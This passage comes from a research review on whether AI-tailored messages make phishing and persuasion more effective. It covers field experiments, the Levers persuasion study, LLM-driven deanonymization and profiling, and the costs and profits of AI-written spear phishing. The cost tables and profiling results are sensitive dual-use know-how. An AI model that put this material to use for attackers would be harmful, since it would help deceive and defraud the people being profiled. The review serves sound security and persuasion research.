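This is better evidence than the AI experiments provide, for two reasons. Both groups received the same text, so the writing and the offer can't explain the difference. The researchers also measured whether students entered a valid password, which is more harmful than a click. The university's login service checked each password, and the researchers never stored any. Students who entered a valid password were told that the server was busy and to try again later. Some came back repeatedly, which suggests that they believed the story and hadn't just clicked out of habit.

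The experiment tested fit to a relationship, though, not to interests. The result may also be higher than it would be today, since many of the students didn't know how easy it is to fake a sender's name. When the researchers revealed the experiment, many were convinced that the team had broken into their email accounts. The researchers had also chosen people who disclosed a lot about themselves online, so the participants weren't typical even of students.

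The researchers planned another version, in which the message would seem to come from a group of friends. Because of a programming error, students instead received a message that was addressed to somebody else and appeared to come from themselves. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their passwords, more than three times the rate for a sensible message from a stranger. The story made no sense, so its plausibility can't explain the result. Perhaps the familiar names were enough to stop people from looking closely.

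*Social Phishing* also mentions a test at the West Point military academy, where 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from a fictitious colonel. The sender wasn't a friend, but cadets care about their grades and have to take colonels seriously. For some groups, a message that fits the whole group's circumstances can work extremely well without research on individuals.

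The Indiana researchers didn't ask for consent, because a warning would have spoiled the experiment, and the university's ethics committee allowed this. The published version of *Social Phishing* reports 30 complaints among 1,731 people, including those whose names the researchers had used as senders. Some students were furious and called for the researchers to be fired. Nobody who commented on the project's website admitted being fooled. The researchers concluded that surveys asking people whether they have fallen for phishing probably underestimate how many have.

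### Messages from a supervisor

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, studied phishing sent from inside an organization, usually from an employee's account that an attacker has taken over. They worked with the security team of a large public university, which sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers.

The emails came in three types. In one, the recipient's supervisor asked for information about professional development. Another came from a university address and invited people to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse, for which the university was planning events. In the third, an unfamiliar colleague offered a remote job. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote a version of all three, and the researchers edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and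 amount of tailoring.

Overall, GPT-4's emails performed about as well as the professional's. The click rate was 12.2% for GPT-4's emails and 10.9% for the professional's, and the shares of people who then entered data such as a password were 5.4% and 4.8%. GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse email, where its click rate was 10.3%, compared with 6.7% for the professional's version. These figures support the claim that models can now write convincing phishing emails, at least when someone tells them what to write about.

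The sender and subject mattered far more:

| Email | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, professional development | 61.8% | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| University address, eclipse glasses | 38.1% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Unfamiliar colleague, remote job | 51.1% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

The supervisor's email got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer and led about ten times as many people to enter data. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email then entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. In this case, at least, the better-fitting email had a larger advantage in getting people to enter data, which is riskier than clicking.

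Bethany and colleagues didn't vary the sender and the subject separately, so either could account for the difference. A supervisor also has power over the recipient, and some people said they had felt pressure to respond quickly, so obedience may explain some of the apparent effect of a good fit. The security team sent the emails past the university's filters, on the assumption that the attacker had already taken over an account inside the university. The results therefore apply only to attackers who have done so.

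Fit also seems to have played a part. Some of those who entered data had talked with their supervisor about professional development earlier the same day. Only three of the 444 employees who supervised others (0.7%) clicked on the job offer, perhaps because people with established careers have little use for a casual remote job. Yet 13.7% of the supervisors clicked on the eclipse email, compared with 8.4% of all employees, so they weren't simply more careful.

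The researchers also surveyed 463 people who had entered data, and 34 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the influence of the internal email address at 4.77, the email's relevance to their personal or professional interests at 4.35, and its urgency at 3.43. With so few replies, these ratings may not represent the whole group, but they suggest that a trusted address matters at least as much as a relevant subject.

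The attacker didn't need to research anyone's hobbies or publications for these emails, only who reported to whom. Apart from names, everyone who got a given version got the same text. Czybik and colleagues therefore class the study as generic phishing. Yet the supervisor's email had about twice the click rate of the LLMs' tailored emails at TU Braunschweig. The two universities aren't directly comparable, especially since the German emails came from outside addresses and followed a warning. Still, knowing who someone's boss is may be more useful to an attacker than knowing their interests.

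### Tailoring to a person or to a workplace

Nearly all of this evidence comes from universities, where staff and students publish a lot about themselves and expect invitations from strangers. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) reports that the rate of dangerous responses to phishing varies greatly between organizations, so a click rate of 10% at one university is a poor guide to the rate at a bank. The ratio between the click rates for tailored and generic phishing might carry over better, but only if the two rates rise and fall together from place to place.

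Two studies of businesses give some support to this view. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated phishing emails to staff at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees, and found that staff were more likely to engage with emails that used personalized phrasing. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, describes an experiment at a professional services firm in which AI-tailored emails got more clicks than past generic emails, and more people completed the action requested. This comparison is weak because the staff or their habits may have changed since the earlier emails.

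The thesis also compared two kinds of tailoring in the same experiment, and emails tailored to the organization led more people to complete the action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that too much personal detail may have made some readers suspicious. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the shared and individual emails had equal click rates, which also suggests that an attacker who knows where people work and what they do there may gain little by learning more about each of them.

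## The view that tailoring adds little to persuasion

Many researchers who run persuasion trials think AI models change minds mainly by supplying plenty of relevant claims, and doubt that tailoring a good general argument to the listener adds much. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), Professor Helen Margetts said that leaders of big tech firms had made "grand claims" about microtargeting by LLMs, but her own results highlighted how persuasive the model's best message was without any targeting.

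People who hold this view accept that AI is persuasive but disagree with others about why. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models changed more minds on British political issues than elite debaters, including four world champions.

### The Levers study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes AI persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. They then discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again, and the researchers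 compared their answers with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

The researchers tried three methods of tailoring. In the simplest, they added the participant's first rating and written explanation to the model's prompt. They also fine-tuned some models, which means they trained them further, using earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. About half of these conversations came with personal information: the rating, the explanation and nine other facts, such as the person's age, education, party and trust in AI.

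The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. In the tailored conversations, the reward model received the personal information before scoring the replies.

Averaged over all three methods, tailoring moved opinion by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The researchers also measured the effects of several other changes:

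| Change | Extra effect on opinion, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring, all methods | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| The next-best instruction | 1.37 | 0.92 to 1.81 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |

The study compares the two instructions with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring almost certainly had some effect, since its interval excludes zero, but a small one. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, about 20 times as much as tailoring added.

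Two of the other instructions also involved adapting to the listener. In "moral reframing", the model linked its case to the listener's moral values, and in "deep canvassing" it drew out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than the basic instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues also rank tailoring below further training, but the evidence for this is less consistent. Using a reward model, with or without personal information, added 2.32 points for open models, which anyone can download and retrain. For commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it added only 0.63 points on average, not much more than tailoring did. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, provide better support. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, although outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed in its training.

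The design may also understate the effect of tailoring. A model given no personal information could still receive participants' views, because they shared them during the conversation. The experiment therefore compared models given a person's views at the start with models that received some of them within a few messages. Trials of single written messages don't have this problem.

### Information density

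The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

They then compared the eight instructions they had given the models. Instructions that led to more claims also tended to change opinions more, with a correlation of 0.76 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With only eight instructions to compare, this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be very weak or almost perfect. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change, so tailoring had about the same effect as one or two more claims.

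The instruction to use facts and evidence may have changed other things about the conversations, such as how confident the model sounded. In their 2026 experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing whether the number of claims affects persuasion. They made some AI models write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's lead over debaters who had practiced against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The restricted models also wrote fewer words and took longer to reply, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But when the researchers analyzed claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion than the number of words.

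The human persuaders in those experiments also provide some evidence about tailoring. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on information. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that models persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

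In the Levers experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so false claims don't necessarily persuade better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests another explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*: a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

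Listeners seem to be poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. If listeners do miss inaccuracies, a false claim about public policy can be convincing without being tailored to the listener.

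### The GPT-4 experiment and later trials

An earlier experiment had cast doubt on tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 people in the United States for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. In July 2023, GPT-4, then the leading public model, wrote an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues for each participant outside the control group. Some people got an argument tailored to between one and nine of their facts, some got a general argument, and others got an argument tailored to false facts about them.

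The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, relative to the control group. The overall figures give more weight to issues with more precise results.

| Issue | Tailored | General | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
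| All four | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The general argument did better overall, but the gap could be due to chance. Judging by the published figures, the true effect of tailoring could be anywhere from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8 points compared with a general argument. That range includes the 0.43 points of the Levers study, so the two results are compatible. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

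The messages tailored to false facts about the reader were about half as persuasive as the general ones, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. GPT-4 was evidently using the facts it was given. In this experiment, tailoring a message to the wrong kind of person reduced its persuasiveness more than accurate tailoring increased it.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with GPT-4 in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, with about 1,800 Americans in each. Every message argued against the participant's existing view. Most kinds of message moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did no better than general ones. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed an effect as small as 0.43 points.

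Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize the main argument of each message. The summaries of tailored and general messages overlapped heavily, although the full texts differed. The researchers wanted this overlap because it meant that neither set of messages simply had better arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 mostly kept the same argument and changed the presentation. A campaigner who knew the audience well might have chosen a different argument.

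Other researchers have found that tailoring helps. Matz, Teeny and colleagues report that messages tailored to psychological traits are more persuasive than untailored ones, and Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads were more persuasive when matched to personality. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting. There are also fewer findings than the attention to microtargeting might suggest. Only one study in the review for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used tailoring.

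Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts, while Teeny and Matz's own research used richer psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually get such data. They added that they had concluded only that tailoring isn't guaranteed to work, not that it can't. The Levers study partly answers the objection, since its models had people's own explanations of their views, but it didn't use personality traits.

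### Why tailoring might add so little

Tailoring an argument can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose a campaign for bicycle lanes has one argument about safety and another about traffic jams, and its audience is half cyclists and half drivers. The invented figures below show how many points each argument moves each group:

| Message | Cyclists | Drivers | Average |
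|---|---|---|---|
| Safety for everyone | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Traffic for everyone | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Safety for cyclists, traffic for drivers | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Perfect tailoring beats the best general message by one point. If the traffic argument moved drivers by only 5 points, safety would be the best argument for both groups, and tailoring would add nothing. Real audiences are often like this, according to research that Hackenburg and Margetts cite, in that political messages tend to move people in broadly similar ways, whatever their demographic group.

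The campaign also has to work out which argument suits whom. If it gives a quarter of each group the wrong one, the average falls to about 7.4, which erases most of the gain. If it is wrong more than 40% of the time, tailoring does worse than sending the safety argument to everyone. Tailoring could therefore weaken a message if the model's predictions about its audience are inaccurate, as may have happened with the messages on China and NATO in the GPT-4 experiment.

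Models misjudge audiences. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a test of nine LLMs on the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. None of the models matched the groups' real views, even when told to answer as a member of the group. A model may also assume that every Democrat holds the most common Democratic opinion, and a message based on that assumption could strike a real Democrat as a stereotype.

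Tailoring can work better with better information about the audience. Hackenburg and Margetts describe earlier work by Ben Tappin, later a lead researcher on the Levers study, and others that found an advantage for demographic and political targeting, though only on some issues. Those researchers first tested which messages worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 tailored its messages without such test results.

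Tailoring may also add little because a strong general message leaves little room for improvement. This is plausible for renewable energy in the GPT-4 experiment, where support was already so high that no message made much difference. It explains the Levers results less well. Tailoring added little there even though the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation.

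### Political arguments and invented events

The best reason to doubt that these results apply to deception is that the models tailored arguments to people's demographics and attitudes but didn't invent events to fit a person's life. The reader of a phishing email has to decide whether a colleague really sent the message or whether a conference exists, which a participant reading about NATO didn't have to do.

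Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to directly mention personal facts about the reader, because people dislike being targeted. Spear phishing emails usually mention such facts, so the experiment can't show how readers respond when they see them.

The participants also knew they were in a study. In the Levers experiments, they read a consent form saying that they might talk with an AI model, and according to Nature Asia (2025), those in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nobody had to win their trust or attention. In an ordinary inbox, a cyclist might open a message about cycling but ignore a general one, and a trial that pays everyone to read the message can't detect that advantage.

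None of this shows that tailoring makes deception work. A good general pretext might work as well as a personal one, as the shared email did in Heiding and colleagues' phishing study.

Still, there is reason to expect a difference. Most people know few details of housing policy or sanctions, so a false claim about these subjects rarely contradicts anything they remember. But the cyclist remembers her own rides, so a lie about one of them has to fit what she knows, and a deceiver who has learned nothing about her can manage that only by luck.

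## The view that AI mainly makes research on targets cheap

On the third view, a skilled person could always write a lie that suited its target, and AI matters mostly because it removes the hours of research. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) make this argument about identifying who is behind an anonymous account. A skilled investigator would also recognize the clues that LLMs use, but LLMs reduce the effort needed to find them.

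*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to cybercrime in general. Attackers used to have to choose between sending the same email to millions of people and studying one valuable target closely, so ordinary people had little reason to fear a targeted attack. An LLM can study each victim separately, which lets attackers tailor attacks to many people.

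About a decade ago, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research defined an attack as scalable, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Generic phishing is scalable, but Herley classed spear phishing that uses facts about the target as non-scalable, because its cost rises in step with the number of people attacked. This is still true with AI, but each profile costs only a few cents to produce, so the increase hardly matters.

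If this view is right, many more people will receive tailored messages, whether or not each message works better than a generic one. This increase depends on how well models do the research. They have to find the right person, gather facts, infer unstated ones and choose which to use, and they can make mistakes at each step.

### Finding the right person

The most obvious danger is confusing the target with someone of the same name. Heiding and colleagues rated the profiles behind their 51 AI-written emails and judged 88% of them accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little or no useful information, and 4%, or two profiles, described someone else. With so few profiles, the true share of useful ones could be from about 77% to 94%. The participants had supplied their affiliation and field, which made even people with common names easy to find. An attacker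 who starts with only a name would probably make more mistakes.

Starting with only email addresses, Czybik and colleagues found public information on 52% of TU Braunschweig's staff. Their system gave extra weight to pages containing the person's email address, but it still confused some people who shared a name. It skipped pages that require a login, so a more thorough attacker could have profiled more staff. But the same search might find much less about people who work outside universities.

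People may also post about their hobbies only under a username. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could connect such accounts to real people, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, the researchers gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, so when it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that these users were easier to identify than most, since people who link their accounts publicly aren't trying to hide.

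A deceiver who already knows the target's name would want to search in the other direction. Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set their LLM system to skip uncertain matches, so that 99% of its answers would be right, it found 45% of the accounts. An older method that compared fixed categories such as employers and cities found 0.1%.

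Everyone in that test had an account to find, but an attacker can't assume that every target does. Lermen and colleagues calculated for Reddit accounts that if only one search in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

### Gathering facts and guessing the rest

The next problem is that many people leave few traces. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' comments about films in one forum with the same users' comments in others. At 90% accuracy, the system identified 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

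Models can fill some of the gaps by inference. Somebody who worries about fitting into a small sports car has probably revealed that they are tall. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that LLMs could infer details such as location, occupation and income from ordinary online posts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, later compared that method with their own system, AutoProfiler, in which four AI agents divide up the planning, collecting, extracting and checking. Both methods used GPT-4 to profile 300 invented people from their comments:

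| Detail | Correct with Staab and colleagues' method | Correct with AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 69% | 81% |
| Education | 73% | 81% |
| Income | 67% | 76% |
| Location | 80% | 88% |
| Occupation | 74% | 95% |

With GPT-5, AutoProfiler reached 98% for occupation but only 79% for income. Du and colleagues also tested it on real Twitter accounts, after masking names, places and organizations in the tweets. Between 82% and 91% of the details it inferred were correct, depending on the model and the group of users. Another LLM graded the results for celebrities, which is a weak check, but the researchers checked the results for academics and PhD students by hand and found similar accuracy.

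A deceiver may care more about hobbies than about age or income. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of research on LLMs and privacy, notes that many profiling attacks search for a fixed list of attributes, whereas a real attacker doesn't know in advance what a person's posts will reveal. AutoProfiler, built by Du and colleagues, has no such list. On Reddit, it found an average of 86 facts about each user. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 and agreed with nearly all of them. Their check shows that the model understood the posts, but people don't always tell the truth about themselves online, and the researchers had no independent record of the users' lives. The users had written an average of 857 posts and comments each, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the system works less well on people who post little.

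Facts also go out of date. A model can detect a contradiction between two posts, but not a change of job that nobody has mentioned. Interests seem to last better. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two sets separated by a one-year gap, then tried to match each user across the sets. Their system correctly matched about a third of the users, and 99% of the matches it made were right. This worked only because much of what people reveal, such as their interests and background, stays the same from year to year.

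An attacker can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attack loses only about 10% of its value. The loss may be larger for email, because a message that congratulates someone on a job they never had could prompt a report to the security team, who might then warn everyone else.

### Choosing what to use

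An email has room for one or two of the dozens of facts a profile may contain. Czybik and colleagues suspected that the models lost the telling details of people with long profiles. To support this, they compared the wording of each profile with its source material, on a scale where 0 means no words in common. The similarity was about 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones. But any summary of a long text has to leave more out, so these figures can't show that the models dropped the wrong details.

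Larger models may choose better. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o to research the targets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails. The researchers who checked one group of emails saw no need to add information when the model had found the right person. They edited the text of 48% of the emails, but usually changed only a word or two.

A model can also draw on photographs. Numaan Huq and David Sancho work for Trend Micro, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. In *From Holiday Snap to Custom Scam in 30 Minutes*, they describe a tool that examined about 30 public Instagram pictures of a person, wrote a profile and ranked the three subjects most likely to hold that person's attention. It then produced an email and a fake website to match. All this took less than half an hour, while two researchers had once spent nearly a week on a similar exercise by hand. The comparison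 somewhat overstates the time saved, because the week included collecting the pictures and the half hour seems not to have.

The tool inferred from one woman's pictures that she had recovered from breast cancer and ranked this as the best subject for an email. Huq and Sancho's demonstration is good evidence that the work is now quick, but poor evidence of its quality, because they didn't measure how often such inferences were right or whether the emails would have fooled anyone.

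### Chatbot memory and connected accounts

Some chatbots remember what their users have told them, and many can connect to a user's email or calendar. An attacker who got into such an account would have far better material than a web search provides. Many of the facts would be recent, and the attacker wouldn't have to rule out other people with the same name. The cyclist might have asked a chatbot to plan a week in the Pyrenees, and mentioned her budget, her dates and a bad knee that she would never discuss in public. But the attacker would first have to break into the account, and easier research does little to help with that.

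Conversations with an AI can reveal who someone is even without names. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews that its AI had conducted with 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It seemed to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, so these numbers are uncertain. Interviews about research may also be unusually revealing, because the agent can match a project with a published paper.

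Email is an even richer source of information about targets. Carlini and colleagues gave LLMs the Enron emails, a public collection of half a million messages from 150 of the energy company's employees. Without human help, a model found that an executive was having an affair with another employee. Asked to find passwords, an LLM found over 600, and more than 95% of its answers were correct. A conventional tool found about half as many and was right less than 70% of the time. Processing the whole collection cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable LLMs, or roughly 40 to 70 cents per employee, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool.

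A stolen mailbox also contains facts about everyone who has written to its owner. The attacker can use these facts to tailor messages to those people and send the messages from an address they already trust.

Even people who publish nothing leave some traces. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that LLMs can infer a person's private attributes from the advertisements they are shown, because advertisers chose them to suit that person. An attacker would need some way to see those advertisements, so they are a less practical source than a public profile.

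### What a message costs

Several of these studies compare the cost of AI with the time a person would need:

| Task | Time by hand | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researching a target and writing an email (Heiding and colleagues) | 34 minutes | 4 cents |
| Researching a target and writing an email (Czybik and colleagues) | 7 minutes | 3 cents |
| Profiling a Twitter user (Du and colleagues) | about an hour | 59 cents |
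| Identifying an anonymous user (Lermen and colleagues) | hours | $1 to $4 |

Heiding and colleagues based their 34-minute figure on only four targets. Research took 23 of those minutes, or about 70%. It took a similar share of the time for the expert at TU Braunschweig, which supports the view that most of the saving is in research rather than writing.

How much AI saves depends on what the attacker's time is worth. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, 34 minutes of work costs about $19. At the global average of $2.25 that Heiding and colleagues use, it costs about $1.26. AI is much cheaper in both cases, but it saves less for criminals who already have cheap labor.

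A simple calculation shows when tailoring pays, assuming that each click earns the attacker $3 on average. That is close to the middle estimate by Heiding and colleagues, who put the payoff from a successful attack at $136 and suppose that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. The $136 comes from an industry estimate and the 2.35% from ordinary online marketing, so the true figure could be very different.

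The table combines the $3 with click rates from TU Braunschweig. The rate for generic emails includes only those sent to people who had public information online. The table counts generic emails as free and prices the expert's seven minutes at both wages.

| Email | Click rate | Income per email | Cost per email | Profit per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.9% | $0.18 | $0.00 | $0.18 |
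| Tailored by LLMs | 10.4% | $0.31 | $0.03 | $0.28 |
| Tailored by hand, global wage | 24.2% | $0.73 | $0.26 | $0.46 |
| Tailored by hand, US wage | 24.2% | $0.73 | $4.03 | −$3.30 |

Tailoring by AI raises the click rate by 4.5 percentage points and costs three cents, so it breaks even when a click is worth about 67 cents. Tailoring by hand at the US wage breaks even only when a click is worth about $22.

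At the global wage, a handwritten email earns more than an AI-written one, but a person can write only eight or nine an hour, for a profit of about $4. The system at TU Braunschweig needed about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, or 80 an hour, for a profit of more than $22. An attacker could also rent more processors, which is easier than finding more experts. On these numbers, AI's advantage is volume, as in the third view, and it lasts only while there are enough people left to profile.

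The calculation leaves out the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate this at 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000, and calculate that an attacker would need about 9,900 targets to recover it. That figure assumes the 54% click rate from their small study. With the 10.4% rate from TU Braunschweig and their other assumptions unchanged, the attacker would need about 66,000 targets. But development is getting cheaper. Huq and Sancho say one researcher used AI to help build their tool in roughly three days.

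### Why some scammers may want to look implausible

Herley argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that a more believable message isn't better for the attacker in every scam. In one online collection of scam emails offering a share of a fortune, 51% mentioned Nigeria, even though many people associate the country with this kind of fraud. A scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would surely name a different country.

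Herley attributes this to the work that replies create. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but the scammer must correspond at length with each person who answers before any money arrives. If the person sees through the story halfway, that work is wasted. An absurd opening puts off skeptical people at the start, so those who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

His model makes this precise. Let d be the share of people replying who will eventually pay, G the profit from each of them, and C the cost of corresponding with someone who won't. Answering everyone is profitable only if

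d > C / (G + C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim pays $2,000 and each wasted correspondence costs the scammer $20 worth of time. At least one in about 100 repliers must pay for the scammer to break even. If an LLM can handle the correspondence for 20 cents, one in about 10,000 is enough. The scammer no longer needs to drive skeptics away and can send a believable opening, including one tailored to the reader, that attracts far more replies.

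LLMs weaken Herley's argument by reducing the labor of corresponding with targets, but only for the part of the conversation they can handle. If a human still has to make a phone call or arrange the payment, the scammer has a reason to screen targets before that point. The argument never applied to phishing that sends victims straight to a fake login page, because nobody has to correspond with them.

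The original explanation may also be wrong. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails scammers send and had no data on which ones succeed. Perhaps most of the Nigerian emails come from beginners who copy a familiar format and rarely make money. In that case, implausibility was never an advantage, and AI would mainly help beginners write better emails.

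### Turning clicks into money

Cheap research on targets increases a criminal's income only if no later step in the scheme limits it. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that most financial crime does have such a limit. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves rely on money mules, who receive the stolen money, often without knowing where it came from, and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice before the payments start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of passwords, and notes that stolen bank logins reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

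Suppose a gang has enough money mules to empty ten accounts a week. Generic phishing gets it 50 passwords a week and tailored phishing gets it 90, but it empties ten accounts either way. The extra passwords help only by letting the gang pick the ten best accounts from a larger set.

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't include the time needed to turn a click into money, so the real profits are probably lower. The $3 per click in the calculation above also leaves out this time. At the average US wage, just over five minutes of human work per click would use up the $3.

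Knowing more about people might help attackers choose victims whose money they can reach, but Herley shows how hard this is. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a trait that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. A love of cycling is unlikely to be such a trait. But cheap research also makes the choice of victim less important. At three cents an email and $136 per success, an attacker can cover the cost of the emails with one success in about 4,500 attempts.

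The bottleneck also matters less when victims send the money themselves, as they do when they pay a false invoice or give in to blackmail. The hard part is then getting the victim to act, and an LLM may help with that. Carlini and colleagues expect criminals who break into a computer to search it for whatever its owner would pay most to keep secret, instead of locking every victim's files and demanding a ransom. They say some of the attacks they tested are still too expensive to use widely, but expect this to change as LLMs get cheaper.

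Some attackers aren't after money. Herley notes that a person who wants a company's files has succeeded once they are inside, since they don't have to recruit a money mule or worry that a transfer will be reversed. Such an attacker may need only one employee to make a mistake, and tailored emails to 3,000 employees would cost $90 at three cents each.

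## Whether the effect of tailoring depends on what the target is asked to do

In the fairer comparison at TU Braunschweig, tailored emails got 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. In the Levers study, tailoring moved political opinions by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Both experiments were large, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

Clicking a link is easier than changing an opinion, which may explain why tailoring appears to have different effects in phishing and persuasion research, but the two literatures also differ in other ways. Phishing researchers tailor the reason for making contact, whereas persuasion researchers tailor the argument. Phishing researchers usually compare a tailored email with a dull generic one, while persuasion researchers usually compare a tailored argument with a general one that is already strong. Phishing results also tend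 to be reported as ratios and persuasion results as percentage points, which can make equal effects look unequal.

### Putting both effects on one scale

Suppose that tailoring doubles the odds that people do what a message asks. The table shows how this one effect looks at different starting rates:

| Without tailoring | With tailoring | Rise in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
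| 6% | 11.3% | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1.05 |

The effect of tailoring looks larger as a ratio and smaller in percentage points when the starting rate is 1% than when it is 50%. Neither measure is therefore reliable for comparing the effect on an email that few people click on with the effect on an opinion that half of them already hold.

The ratio of the odds is safer. It can also be converted into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. To plan an experiment of their own, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used a standard formula for this, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

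effect in standard deviations = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

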